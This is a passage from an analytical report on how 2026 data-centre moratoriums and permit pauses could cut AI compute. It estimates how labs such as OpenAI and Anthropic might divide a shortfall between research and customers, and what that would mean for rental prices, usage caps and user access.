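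Still, the audit may understate the effect of opposition in later years. A project cancelled in 2026 might otherwise have opened in 2029 or 2030, too late to appear in a comparison with 2027. SemiAnalysis would reply that developers have proposed far more than anyone can build, so another project will take its place. That argument is persuasive while good sites are plentiful, but less so if communities reject the best ones. Morgan Stanley's analysts are more worried. Fortune reports that they do not expect a nationwide moratorium and see the main constraint as the accumulation of local decisions, which federal policy cannot control.

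### How companies replace lost capacity

The audit stops at delayed projects. To get from there to missing compute, an analyst has to subtract whatever companies do instead.

A developer can respond to a limit by moving to another county or state, and does not always have to move the whole project. *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?* (Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) describes how xAI's Colossus 2 sits in Memphis, Tennessee, a few hundred metres north of the Mississippi border, while its power plant is in Southaven, Mississippi. Campaigners cite Memphis as a case of a project that crossed a state line, although the data centre stayed in Tennessee. Because the plant is in Mississippi, xAI needed its air permit from that state instead of from the Tennessee county that had permitted turbines for its first Memphis site. Mississippi let the turbines run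 for up to 12 months as "temporary" equipment without an air permit, an exemption that opponents are challenging in federal court. In March 2026 the state approved a permanent plant with 41 turbines and 1.2 GW of capacity.

That worked because Memphis is on a border and xAI could buy an old power-plant site next to it. A developer who has to start again in another state needs land, permits and power there. Knuhtsen and colleagues say it can take more than four years to go from buying land to delivering a data centre. A company already preparing several sites can switch faster by bringing one forward, but the estimate counts only the time gained. A replacement campus that opens in 2028 instead of 2029 adds to *R* for one year.

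Behind-the-meter power helps when the limit is on grid connections. Holbrook and colleagues count 75 GW of binding orders for on-site generating equipment to power AI compute, including about 20 GW from the second quarter of 2026. Far less is running, and they expect about 3 GW of US computing equipment to use on-site power by the end of 2026. One of the largest examples is a 1.4 GW OpenAI campus in Shackelford County, Texas, which will run on more than 500 gas engines.

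Cost is unlikely to stop companies from doing this. Holbrook and colleagues estimate that a plant that can supply 1 GW of computing equipment costs about $5 billion, and that selling model access on that much capacity brings in up to $100 billion a year. On those figures, the plant pays for itself in about 20 days. The revenue estimate is for a very profitable use of the chips, and a company cannot sell all its research compute to customers. But even at a tenth of the revenue, with the same margin, the plant would pay for itself in about seven months.

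On-site power can run into other limits, as it did at Project Jupiter. The developer proposed two gas plants and asked the state to cap each just below 250 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, the level at which a full federal review begins. State officials calculated that the plants could emit up to 521 and 388 tons. In April 2026 Oracle withdrew the turbine applications and turned to fuel cells, which emit much less but still need gas. The project depended on a single pipeline, which New Mexico's land office had denied a right of way across state land in March. In May federal officials opened a longer review. SemiAnalysis moved its forecast for first power from 2027 to 2029, even though Oracle had enough money and customers for the site.

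Operators can also make up lost capacity by putting newer chips in existing buildings. Suppose an operator refills a 100 MW site after two years with chips that do about 78% more work per megawatt, in line with the improvement in OpenAI's fleet. The site goes from about 90,000 H100-equivalents to 160,000, a gain of 70,000, which is as much as about 44 MW of new building would add with the same chips. But the operator has to take out chips that still work, and an older building may not have the cooling for modern racks. If the operator had planned the upgrade anyway, the gain belongs in the baseline and does not reduce the shortfall.

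Companies can also build abroad. By SemiAnalysis's forecasts, about 12 GW of the 50 GW due in 2027 will be outside the United States, so foreign sites would have to grow very quickly to replace a large American loss. Those sites may also meet the same resistance. *The great data centre slowdown has begun* (Khanna, 2026) reports protests by more than 100 groups across 15 European countries in November, and opposition in Chile, India and the suburbs of Tokyo.

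### Singapore, Johor and Dublin

American moratoriums are too recent to show how well substitution works over several years, but Singapore's government stopped approving new data centres in 2019, over concerns about land and electricity. It reopened applications in 2022 and awarded only about 80 MW in the first round, in 2023. Johor, the Malaysian state across a narrow strait from Singapore, had hardly any data centres in 2021 but several hundred megawatts in operation by the end of 2024.

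Some of that growth was clearly displaced from Singapore, because a data centre in Johor can serve users in Singapore almost as well as one in the city. But Johor also had cheap land and power, and the AI boom arrived at the same time, so Johor would have grown somewhat without the pause. Most of its expansion came after the pause had been in place for two years, which suggests that a limit can create a regional shortfall before neighbours catch up. Khanna now lists Johor among the places where residents are pushing back against data centres.

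By 2022 Ireland's grid operator, EirGrid, had in effect stopped offering connections to new data centres in the Dublin area, and it expected the restriction to last until about 2028. Data centres' electricity use kept rising because operators with existing connection agreements continued to fill their buildings. Ireland's Central Statistics Office put data centres' share of metered electricity at 14% in 2021 and 22% in 2024. The freeze held back later projects, but people could still use cloud services because companies could build in other countries.

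Developers shut out of Singapore could build across the strait, and those shut out of Dublin could build in another European city. Neither case is therefore much of a guide to a limit that covers most of the places where AI companies want to build.

### Why the shortfall arrives late

Construction times explain Dublin's pattern. Buildings that already have permits keep opening for a year or more after a freeze on new permits. Epoch AI estimates that a data centre takes one to two years to build, and that a very large one with its power plant takes two to three. Barkin and colleagues find that about three-quarters of the 33.8 GW due in 2027 in the top 20 states is already under construction, whereas most of the capacity due in 2028 is not.

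If a country froze data-centre permits for all of 2027, and projects normally opened 18 months after receiving a permit, the freeze would not reduce capacity until the middle of 2028, six months after it ended. The shortfall would then grow as the projects that would have received permits in 2027 failed to open, reaching a full year's worth of new capacity by the middle of 2029.

How quickly the gap closes depends on how fast developers can build the delayed projects. If they can build them alongside the next year's projects, the gap could close soon after that year. If electricians, transformers or permit officials are scarce, every later project may run late too. The freeze's effect will not be visible in the state of AI services in December 2027.

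A halt that also covers sites under construction, like the one in the Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill, affects computing capacity much sooner because it stops buildings that are due to open in the next few months.

### When a limit adds to other shortages

Data centres need chips, power and buildings in matching amounts, so the scarcest of the three limits total computing capacity. Suppose chip factories deliver enough chips in a year for 30 GW of data centres, and developers have 38 GW of space ready. A moratorium that removes 2.3 GW of space doesn't reduce computing capacity, because the chips go into other buildings. A moratorium that removes 10 GW leaves space for only 28 GW of chips, so it reduces capacity by 2 GW.

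Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel think memory and logic chips could become the main constraint in 2027 and 2028. Chip supply also responds slowly, because a new cutting-edge factory takes four to five years by Epoch AI's estimate. If chips do become the main constraint, moderate limits on data centres would remove little computing capacity in those years. Upgrading old buildings would also help less, since each new chip installed in an old building would be unavailable for a new one.

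Electricity is already short. In *US Grid Constraints*, Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues (2026) estimate that the US grid is gaining barely 15 GW of dependable capacity a year for all users, while data centres alone are adding more than 20 GW of demand. They expect the grid's spare capacity to run out by 2027. They also describe utilities promising a connection of, for example, 500 MW for 2027 and later delaying it to 2029. A one-year permit pause in 2027 would make no difference to such a project if the developer could get the permit while waiting for the utility.

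Delays add up when one step has to wait for another. Large gas turbines and their transformers now take three to four years to arrive. A developer who can order them during a moratorium loses no time. But a lender may refuse to finance the deposit until the project has its permit, in which case a one-year moratorium delays both the order and the opening by a year. Holbrook and colleagues describe a similar problem even without a moratorium, in which developers need early funding to produce a credible schedule but can't get the funding without one.

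Two limits together can also hold up large projects that could have gone ahead under either one alone. In Texas, the audit of grid connections that began in August gave developers a reason to generate their own power, but the September pause on environmental permits then delayed on-site generation as well.

However, a blocked project can help others. Holbrook and colleagues report an emerging second-hand market in turbines that developers ordered for failed projects. When a limit stops a campus in one state, its turbines may let a campus in another state open earlier, and *R* should include this effect.

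### A lab with 20% less compute

The local moratoriums in SemiAnalysis's audit are far too small to cause a 20% shortfall across the industry. A large shortfall is still worth examining because stronger limits are politically possible and one lab can bear most of a loss.

AI labs' compute grows so fast that a short delay leaves them with much less than they would have had. If a lab's compute would multiply by *g* each year, and a limit delays all its growth by *d* years, the shortfall is 1 − *g*^(−*d*) of the compute it would have had. OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled in 2025. At that rate, a delay of about two months produces a 20% shortfall. For a lab that doubles its compute each year, a delay of about four months produces the same shortfall.

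A complete halt to new installations, upgrades and building abroad would therefore remove more than 20% of computing capacity within two to four months. The Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill comes closest to such a halt. A nationwide freeze on new permits could also remove that much, but the effect would probably take more than a year to show.

SemiAnalysis expects the United States to add about 121 GW from 2026 to 2028, so state pauses would have to remove at least 24 GW to cause a 20% national shortfall at the end of 2028. That is roughly everything due that year in Texas, Ohio and Oregon, and many of those projects would escape a pause or move elsewhere. More large states would have to join, and the pauses would have to cover on-site power and delay projects beyond 2028. This is less far-fetched than it was before the November elections. Khanna notes that Democrats won the governors' races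 in Texas, Ohio and Georgia after promising to pause or limit data centres.

A much narrower rule could remove 20% of a single lab's expected capacity. A lab expecting 7 GW in total would lose that share if one 1.4 GW campus were delayed, unless its cloud provider could find space elsewhere. A local limit with almost no effect on the national total could therefore cause a 20% loss for a lab that had concentrated its plans in the county the limit covers.

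The worked example starts from that result and doesn't specify its cause. Without the limit, a lab would have 100 units of compute on a given date, 50 for customers and 50 for research. With the limit, it has 80. The lab may still be growing quickly. If it had 25 units a year earlier, it has more than tripled its compute. But it has made plans and promises that require 100 units, so it has to decide which to cut.

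## How AI companies divide a shortage

The lab in the worked example can take its missing 20 units from customers, from research or from both:

| What the lab protects | Compute for customers | Research compute |
|---|---|---|
| Research | 30 (down 40%) | 50 |
| Services for customers | 50 | 30 (down 40%) |
| Neither | 40 (down 20%) | 40 (down 20%) |

These falls are relative to the lab's plans. If the lab split its 25 units evenly a year earlier, customers had 12.5 then, and even 30 is more than twice that. They would notice a shortage only because demand had grown even faster.

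If one activity absorbs the whole shortage, its proportional cut is the missing compute divided by the compute it would have used. A lab that planned 60 units for research and 40 for customers, but is 20 units short, would lose either a third of its research compute or half of its compute for services. The two cuts would be equal if the lab had planned an even split, but many labs don't divide their compute evenly.

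### How labs split their compute

Most figures for the leading American labs come from leaked or partial accounts. Epoch AI earlier estimated that OpenAI spent roughly $5 billion on research compute and $2 billion on inference in 2024. For 2025, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) puts OpenAI's research compute at about $8 billion of a reported $16.3 billion cloud bill. Serving customers therefore accounted for about two-thirds of the increase in spending, and its share of the total rose from under 30% to about half.

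Epoch AI can check OpenAI's total computing capacity, but not how the company divides it. OpenAI's cloud bill implies that it had about 1.64 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, which is close to the estimate based on its power capacity.

Anthropic leaned more towards research in 2025, with $4.1 billion for training and $2.7 billion for inference. The news site The Information reported the training figure, which Epoch AI treats as all of Anthropic's research compute. Epoch AI worked out the inference figure from Anthropic's $4.5 billion in revenue and a reported gross margin of 40%, which means that serving customers cost the other 60%, or $2.7 billion. This assumes that compute is the only cost of serving customers. Anthropic also paid cloud companies about $360 million that year as their share of sales, and if that was part of the 60%, inference cost nearer $2.3 billion. The $4.1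 billion and $2.7 billion add up to $6.8 billion, which matches Anthropic's reported cloud bill, but The Information was the source for that too, so the match is weak confirmation.

The most reliable figures come from two much smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which had to publish detailed accounts when they listed their shares in January 2026. Both spent far more on research than on serving customers. The last two columns of this table apply the example's 20% shortfall to each company, assuming that a dollar buys as much compute for research as for serving customers.

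| Company and period | Research compute | Inference | Fall in services if research is protected | Fall in research if services are protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5bn | $2bn | 70% | 28% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | about $8bn | about $8bn | 40% | 40% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1bn | $2.7bn | 50% | 33% |
| MiniMax, January–September 2025 | $142m | $38m | 95% | 25% |
| Z.ai, January–June 2025 | $183m | $9m | not possible | 21% |

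Z.ai could not have protected its research from a 20% compute shortfall. Closing every service would have freed about 5% of its compute, so the other 15% would have had to come from research.

Anthropic's 2026 share prospectus gives better totals but doesn't split them between research and customers. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reports the total for the first half of the year. Sacra's company profile, *Anthropic*, gives a figure of $9.863 billion for the third quarter alone.

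An outsider can still narrow the range by assuming a gross margin. SmarterX reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expects the industry to settle at a roughly even split between training and inference, with a gross margin of about 75% on inference. At that margin, Anthropic's third-quarter revenue of $17.0 billion would have cost $4.2 billion to serve, or 43% of its compute bill. At a 60% margin, serving customers would have taken 69% of the bill. The margin can't have been as low as the 40% of 2025, because serving customers would then have cost more than the whole bill. An even split would need a margin of about 71%, which is plausible, but the calculation is too sensitive to the margin to show whether customers or research got more.

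The only 2026 figure for OpenAI is a planned total. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute that year, about three times what it spent in 2025.

### What pulls a lab each way

A lab that has to cut services has some reason to limit subscribers before businesses that pay by usage. It loses revenue immediately when it can't serve a business's request, but subscribers pay the same fee when their use is limited, at least until they cancel. Customers who pay by usage provided 79% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and subscribers provided the other 21%.

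Contracts give a lab's revenue limited protection. At the end of September Anthropic had $13.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come, less than it had earned in the previous three months. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that its customers can leave at any time while its own compute commitments remain. Those commitments total about $895.4 billion, with $69.8 billion due within a year. Many companies already use both Anthropic's and OpenAI's models and move work between them, so a lab could lose a good deal of business to a rival after a month of poor service.

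Revenue from services also funds research. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis argues that a lab can now spend $10 on inference capacity, earn $50 from it and put the profit into training. On that reasoning, a lab that cuts services to protect research soon has less money for research. But the argument depends on the lab finding more compute to buy. Under a tight limit on data centres, profit can't increase the total supply of chips, so the lab can only use it to take chips from somebody else.

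The argument for protecting research is that AI companies are competing over the next model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as a plan for AI to speed up Anthropic's own research, with a warning that the company will lose to its rivals if this fails. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports that Anthropic added in an amendment a week later that it may "imminently" meet its own definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". A company that believes this will be very reluctant to take chips from its researchers.

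Weak research eventually reduces revenue too. Anthropic's revenue grew by 144% in the second quarter of 2026 and by 47% in the third. Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown largely to a temporary decline in the quality of its models relative to rivals', though he also mentions customers' concerns about data retention and a possible seasonal dip. If he is right about quality, protecting services by cutting research only delays the loss of customers.

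Labs with generous investors can tolerate lower revenue for longer. OpenAI had $13.07 billion in revenue and $34 billion in costs in 2025, according to leaked accounts described in capefearadvisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September 2026.

How long the shortage lasts probably matters as much as any of these factors. A lab can postpone experiments for a few weeks with little harm, while a customer whose requests fail may switch to another company the same day. A year of postponed experiments would make the next model worse or later, and the lab would then have a much stronger reason to limit customers' use as well.

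### Compute that a lab cannot move

The example has so far treated all 80 units as interchangeable, but a lab doesn't control all the chips that run its models. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to Anthropic's models through their own cloud platforms, and Epoch AI notes that a developer may be unable to switch those chips to research.

Epoch AI estimates that serving models through cloud companies' platforms took roughly 10% of Anthropic's compute in 2025. It inferred about $1 billion in platform sales from the $360 million that cloud companies received and their likely share of each sale. Those sales would be 20–25% of inference revenue, and inference used less than half of Anthropic's compute. If 10 of the example lab's 50 service units ran on such platforms and it wanted to protect research, it would have to take all 20 missing units from the other 40, so its own apps and direct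 customers would lose half their compute instead of 40%.

The chips Microsoft used to run OpenAI's models may have equalled as much as a quarter of OpenAI's own fleet in 2025. They are probably not included in OpenAI's 1.9 GW, and OpenAI could not count on them to make up a shortage of computing power for its research.

Location also restricts some services. Anthropic says customers in finance, healthcare and government increasingly need computers in their own region to meet rules on where data may go. It says it is adding inference capacity in Asia and Europe partly for them. A lab that lost a European site could not simply serve a European bank from Texas, even with spare research chips there. A regional limit could therefore cut services in that region while the lab's research continued elsewhere.

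Chip type is less of a barrier, at least for Anthropic. It trains and runs its models on all three of its main kinds of chip: Amazon's Trainium, Google's TPUs and Nvidia's GPUs.

### How labs can outbid other users

A lab that is short of compute can also rent it from someone else. At the end of 2025, there was plenty of compute outside the leading labs. Epoch AI's median estimates, in H100-equivalents, are 1.74 million for OpenAI, 1.58 million for Google DeepMind, 1.19 million for Anthropic, 1.00 million for Meta Superintelligence Labs and 0.62 million for SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), which add up to about 6.1 million.

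The world total is less certain. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents, but some were still in transit or awaiting installation. If chips take three months to come into use, about 16 million were running and the five labs used 38% of them. If they take six months, about 12 million were running and the labs used about half. Epoch AI concluded that the five probably had less than half.

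Smaller AI developers used some of the rest, as did companies that run open-weight models, which anyone can download. Other chips were used to generate images and audio, work on problems in biology and robotics, or choose the posts and advertisements that people see online.

The leading labs can pay more than many of these users. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) identifies nearly $50 billion of debt behind an expansion that Anthropic announced when its annualised revenue was under $9 billion. Investors committed $34.5 billion for more than 1 GW of Google's TPUs and about $15.2 billion for five data centres. Broadcom, which supplies the chips, promised to cover most of any loss on $30 billion of the chip debt if Anthropic stopped paying. Google gave similar support to the data centres. A university or a start-up is unlikely to get such backing.

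However, if a limit stops companies from building new sites, more borrowing mostly raises the price of existing ones.

Compute prices had already risen before the state pauses of 2026. In April, Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported that the industry was not buying enough compute to meet demand, even though the biggest cloud companies were set to invest nearly $700 billion that year. By May, hourly GPU rental prices had risen by about 30%, and Epoch AI considered OpenAI and Anthropic the most likely cause.

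### Anthropic rents Colossus 1

Colossus 1 is the first of two large data centres that xAI built in Memphis for its own models. Its first 100,000 Nvidia chips began running in September 2024, and by the end of 2025 the site had about 230,000 chips, equivalent in computing power to about 276,000 H100s. SpaceX then acquired xAI and its data centres.

Anthropic was running short of computing power. Its annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first three months of 2026, and it had cut some subscribers' limits at busy hours. In *AI*, Parekh quotes a New York Times report in which Amodei said the rapid growth had exponentially increased the company's need for computing power.

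In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 for $1.25 billion a month. It expected more than 300 MW within the month, far sooner than any new site could have opened. It relaxed several usage limits the day it announced the deal and said the new capacity would directly help its subscribers. Colossus 1 alone equalled almost a quarter of the compute Anthropic had at the end of 2025, so a lease of this size could nearly make up the example lab's missing 20 units.

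The lease added no chips to the world's supply, so the compute came from SpaceX's own AI lab. By mid-2026 the two Colossus sites had about 1.4 million H100-equivalents. Leasing out Colossus 1, a fifth of that total, left SpaceXAI with 1.1 million, still far more than it had used at the end of 2025. SpaceX apparently preferred $15 billion a year in rent to a larger research programme.

Google, which probably owns more AI compute than any other company, then became SpaceX's second large tenant. From October it was to pay $920 million a month for 110,000 chips, probably equal to about 280,000 H100s, or about $4.50 an hour for each H100-equivalent. In August 2025 long-term rentals cost $1.30 to $1.60 an hour, and even the higher price would have been only about $2.10 after a 30% rise. The deal may include services that an ordinary rental doesn't, but it still suggests a company in a hurry pays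 a very large premium.

Anthropic's accounts show that it spent $5.0 billion on short-term compute in the third quarter, about half of its compute bill. The company says this costs "significantly more" than capacity under its multi-year contracts. The Colossus lease would account for three-quarters of the $5.0 billion if Anthropic counts it as short-term. The lease runs to May 2029, but either side can end it with 90 days' notice. If the example lab filled its gap with a similar lease, it could lose that capacity three months later.

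Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to a loss of $567 million in the third. Short-term compute contributed to the drop, as did a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching donations. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that the adjusted operating margin, which excludes donations and share-based pay, fell from 19% to 15%, largely because compute became more expensive. Anthropic could afford to give up a few points of margin instead of 20% of its compute.

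### Who bears the loss

Suppose the limit affects only the example lab, and everyone else has 900 units between them. If the lab rents 20 units from the others, it is back to 100 and they lose 2.2% on average. The losses would be uneven, because users who can't match the lab's price give up their chips first. If all 20 units come from start-ups and universities that rent 100 units between them, those users lose 20%, the same share the lab would have lost.

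A limit across the whole industry is harder to escape. Let the world have 1,000 units, with 400 at the five leading labs and 600 elsewhere, and let the limit remove 200. If the labs buy their way back to 400, everyone else is left with 400 and loses a third. In general, when the labs protect themselves completely, the others lose

*f* / (1 − *L*)

of their compute, where *f* is the overall shortfall and *L* is the labs' share of compute before the limit. With a 20% shortfall, the others lose half if the labs' share is 60%, and everything if it is 80%. Above that, the labs cannot avoid a cut however much they pay.

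Epoch AI illustrates how fast the spare capacity could disappear. If OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple it every year while the total triples, they reach 40% in two and a half years and about 80% in five. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Anthropic's compute spending has recently grown fourfold a year, consistent with that pace, while OpenAI's has grown threefold. A limit would therefore affect other users more than the labs in 2027, but the reverse would be true in 2030.

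Even now, much of the other 600 units is not for rent. Meta uses AI chips to choose posts and advertisements for a business that earns over $200 billion a year, and would give them up only for a high price. More units are under long contracts. If only half of the 600 were open to bidders, the labs' 200 would come from those 300, whose current users would lose two-thirds of their compute.

The labs also compete with one another for chips, sometimes from the same supplier. Google needs chips for its own lab, Google DeepMind, but it also rents them to Anthropic, which has committed about $121.3 billion to Google's cloud. If a limit left Google short of chips, it would have to divide them between its own models and a competitor's, and its contracts might partly determine the split.

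### Whether limits spare frontier training

If competition over the next model outweighed everything else, a limit on data centres would reduce the deployment of AI without affecting frontier training. Some of what happened in 2026 fits that claim. In the spring, Anthropic rationed users at busy hours but kept releasing new models. A final training run also takes a small share of the compute, so a lab can cut much of its other research before cutting the run itself.

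Other evidence suggests that AI companies don't always put research ahead of customers. Most of the compute spending that OpenAI added in 2025 went to serving customers. A lab with few paying users, such as Z.ai, has almost nothing to cut except research. Anthropic assigned its largest emergency purchase to subscribers, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because serving subscribers from chips in Memphis can free other chips for research.

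None of these cases is a clean test of how a lab would respond to data-centre limits. OpenAI's total compute was growing quickly, so its research could lose share and still expand. Anthropic's shortage came from a surge in demand, which made compute scarce and customers more valuable at the same time. A lab that lost a campus to a moratorium would have no such surge and might divide its compute differently.

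The claim would be wrong if a lab lost planned capacity and then cut research by a larger percentage than services. In the example, that means research below 40 units and services above 40. An investigator would need to know how the lab split its compute before and after the loss, and what it had planned, because both activities might still be growing. Without the plans, the investigator could make a rough comparison with a rival whose sites opened on time. If researchers had smaller computing budgets and the gaps between models grew longer while customers' limits stayed the same, that would be indirect evidence that the lab had cut research instead. Tighter customer limits without cuts to research budgets would support the claim.

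Anthropic's published accounts would not show how it divides a shortage, because they combine compute for customers and research in one figure. Requiring labs to report the two separately each quarter would be a small burden and would make it possible to test this. Until then, a reasonable central estimate for the example lab, if it cannot rent replacement compute, is a 20% cut to each, with a 40% cut to either as the extreme.

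## What users lose in price and access

If the example lab fully protected its research, its customers would have 40% less compute than the lab had planned for them. The 2026 shortage is the best available evidence of what that would be like. Surging demand caused that shortage, rather than data-centre bans. New York's pause, the first statewide one, came almost four months after Anthropic tightened its usage limits. The shortage is therefore good evidence of how companies ration, but weaker evidence of how much a limit would raise prices.

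### The shortage of 2026

Anthropic had not expected to need so much compute. *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, quotes Amodei as saying in May that the company had planned for tenfold growth and had seen closer to 80-fold. The company had also been deliberately cautious about buying compute. In April Axios reported that Amodei had said there was "no hedge on earth" against buying too much, and had indicated that he would rather lose some customers for a while.

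SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that memory prices rose steeply early in the year, that server makers then raised their own prices, and that some operators delayed or abandoned new clusters.

Heavy users of Anthropic's Claude models noticed the effects first. In late March, some used up a five-hour allowance in 20 minutes, according to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?*. Anthropic told subscribers that their sessions would count faster against their limits at peak hours, which Tech Brew's *The great compute crunch* gives as 8 am to 2 pm Eastern time on weekdays. It also stopped people from using their flat-rate allowance through some outside tools.

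OpenAI began closing Sora, its video generator, partly to free up compute. In April it introduced a $100-a-month subscription, between its $20 and $200 plans, and set daily limits on the $20 plan. But it had more compute than Anthropic, and when Anthropic capped use at peak hours, OpenAI said it would double its own usage limits.

In early May a developer on Anthropic's $20 plan lost access to Claude Code, the company's coding agent, days after subscribing. The same week, Anthropic announced its lease of Colossus 1. It also stopped reducing Claude Code's usage limits at peak hours, about six weeks after it had started, and doubled the five-hour limits on paid plans. Developers who pay by usage got higher limits too.

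Companies still faced rationing in November, when the research firm Futurum asked them whether rate limits, capacity caps or plan allowances had slowed or blocked their work in the past 30 days. Patience, who published the results, reports that 62% of those using Claude said yes, compared with 37% for ChatGPT and 32% for Google's Gemini. Some companies would hit limits even without a shortage, because every plan has an allowance. But the ranking is what we would expect if Anthropic had the worst shortage of compute.

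### GPU rental prices

The price of a one-year H100 rental rose almost 40% on SemiAnalysis's index, from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. Short-term rentals were sold out from February to April. The price increase reversed only part of an earlier fall. SemiAnalysis's *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* gives a range of $2.65 to $3.30 an hour for the same kind of contract in late 2023, when the chip was much newer.

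Chip rents kept rising into the autumn. An H100 cost $3.28 an hour to rent in early September, up 22% in a month, according to figures from the trading platform Ornn reported by 정 (2026) in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*. The cloud company Nebius then raised its hourly rates for four Nvidia chips by 17% to 21% from 1 October, Scott (2026) reported in *Nebius (NASDAQ: NBIS) Hikes AI Compute Prices*.

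These figures do not form one series. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports a median advertised price of $3.53 in the same October week. Comparing one month's transaction prices with another month's advertised prices could therefore show a large rise or fall that never happened.

Rental prices for newer chips fell in November. *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell GPU租金最高约35% 并低价转租Anthropic退还的H200芯片*, a Chinese news story reposted by SpaceX资讯 (2026), gives Ornn's prices. The H200 had fallen 16% from its peak on 11 November, to $6.53 an hour, and the B300 had fallen 24% from its peak in mid-October. Anthropic had decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 of SpaceX's H200s. By 30 November, Parekh was writing about investors' fears of a glut.

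The H200 still cost 43% more than in early September. As of early December 2026, the shortage seems to be easing from a very high level, but it could return with the next jump in demand.

### Why companies ration before they raise prices

Most of the 2026 measures were caps, not price rises. Lennart Heim, an AI policy researcher, told Scientific American that he thinks companies currently prefer caps because everybody still gets to use the product. Flat monthly fees give companies another reason, because someone who uses a model ten times as heavily costs roughly ten times as much to serve but pays the same $20. A cap affects mainly those heavy users, whereas a higher fee would also drive away light users, whose departure would free very little compute.

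New tiers let heavy users pay for what they use. *How should AI be priced?*, from the Toulouse School of Economics, explains that when a company sells plans with different token budgets, customers choose the one that fits their expected use, so the company learns how many tokens each customer wants without having to know what they are for.

Use peaks when most customers are awake, and a peak-hour cap also moves some of it to hours when chips are free, which a higher monthly fee would not do. A company can lift a cap in a day, as Anthropic did in May, which is useful if it expects new chips soon. A long data-centre limit would make this flexibility less useful, and companies would probably raise prices sooner than they did in 2026.

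For subscribers, a cut in access can amount to a price increase. If the fee stays at $20 and the allowance shrinks by 40%, anyone who uses the whole allowance pays 1.67 times as much per answer.

Companies can also save compute in ways that are harder to see. ChatGPT's Auto mode routes each question to either a powerful model or a quick one, and Anthropic began defaulting to Sonnet, one of its smaller models. A few weeks before the March limits, the head of Claude Code said the company had lowered a default setting for how the model thinks. These changes may not matter for simple questions, but on hard ones the customer gets a worse answer at the same price and may not know why.

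Answers can get slower too, because one rack serves many people at once. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) models a 72-chip Nvidia rack running Kimi K2.6, a large Chinese model. With fairly short requests, each extra user up to about 870 slows the others a little but raises the rack's total output. Beyond that, extra users only make everyone wait longer. A company that already fills its racks therefore can't get much more output by slowing people down further.

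A lab can also hold back a finished model until it has enough chips to serve it. Outsiders would find this delay hard to detect, because companies rarely announce release dates well in advance.

### What a 40% cut does to prices

Suppose that a company, or the whole market, lets prices do the rationing. The size of the increase depends on the elasticity of demand, *e*: roughly, the percentage by which use falls when the price rises by 1%. If *e* is the same at every price, use is proportional to *p*^(−*e*), where *p* is the price. To bring use down to 0.6 of its former level, the price has to rise by a factor of

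0.6^(−1/*e*)

which is 1.67 when *e* is 1 and 1.29 when *e* is 2. Smaller and larger cuts work the same way:

| Cut in services | *e* = 0.5 | *e* = 1 | *e* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.56 | 1.25 | 1.12 |
| 40% | 2.78 | 1.67 | 1.29 |
| 60% | 6.25 | 2.50 | 1.58 |

The bottom row is relevant to labs that spend most of their compute on research. Serving customers made up less than a third of Anthropic's compute bill in the first half of 2026, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026). A lab with that split would have to cut the compute for its services by more than 60% to protect its research from a 20% shortfall in total compute.

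Estimates of the elasticity vary enormously. *State of AI* (2026) examines 100 trillion tokens of traffic on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can choose among many companies' models. It finds that models priced 10% lower get only 0.5% to 0.7% more use, an elasticity of about 0.06. This comparison misses most of the effect of price, because expensive models tend to be better and people use them for that reason. If 0.06 were the elasticity of demand for AI as a whole, a 40% cut in supply would multiply prices more than a thousandfold, which is implausible.

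*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) compares sellers of the same open model on OpenRouter and estimates a short-run price elasticity of demand just above one. *Tokens Aren't Fungible* (whoisnnamdi) gets almost exactly one from a separate analysis of OpenRouter data. But a developer who switches to a cheaper seller is still using AI, so the elasticity for AI as a whole should be lower than either estimate, at least in the short run.

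SemiAnalysis also thinks demand is fairly inelastic for now. It argues that if AI tools return five to ten times what they cost, prices could rise a lot before many businesses cut back.

Other economists expect the opposite. *The Economics of Proof-of-Useful-Work* (2026) assumes an elasticity above one, because lower prices make new uses worthwhile. That may well be right over several years, as companies find uses for AI and build products around it, but a sudden limit gives them much less time to adjust.

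For the first months of an industry-wide limit, a demand elasticity between 0.5 and 1 seems a reasonable guess, at which a 40% cut in services would raise prices by a factor of 1.7 to 2.8. A lab acting alone could not raise its prices that much, because its customers would go to a rival. Its effective elasticity might be 2 or more, which gives it another reason to use caps.

### Why prices might fall anyway

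All these factors are relative to what prices would have been without the limit, not to last year's prices. Capacity to serve AI models is growing so fast that users might not see prices rise at all. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in the year to mid-2026, while computing power alone grew 2.6 times. The difference comes from newer chips, which are better suited to running agents.

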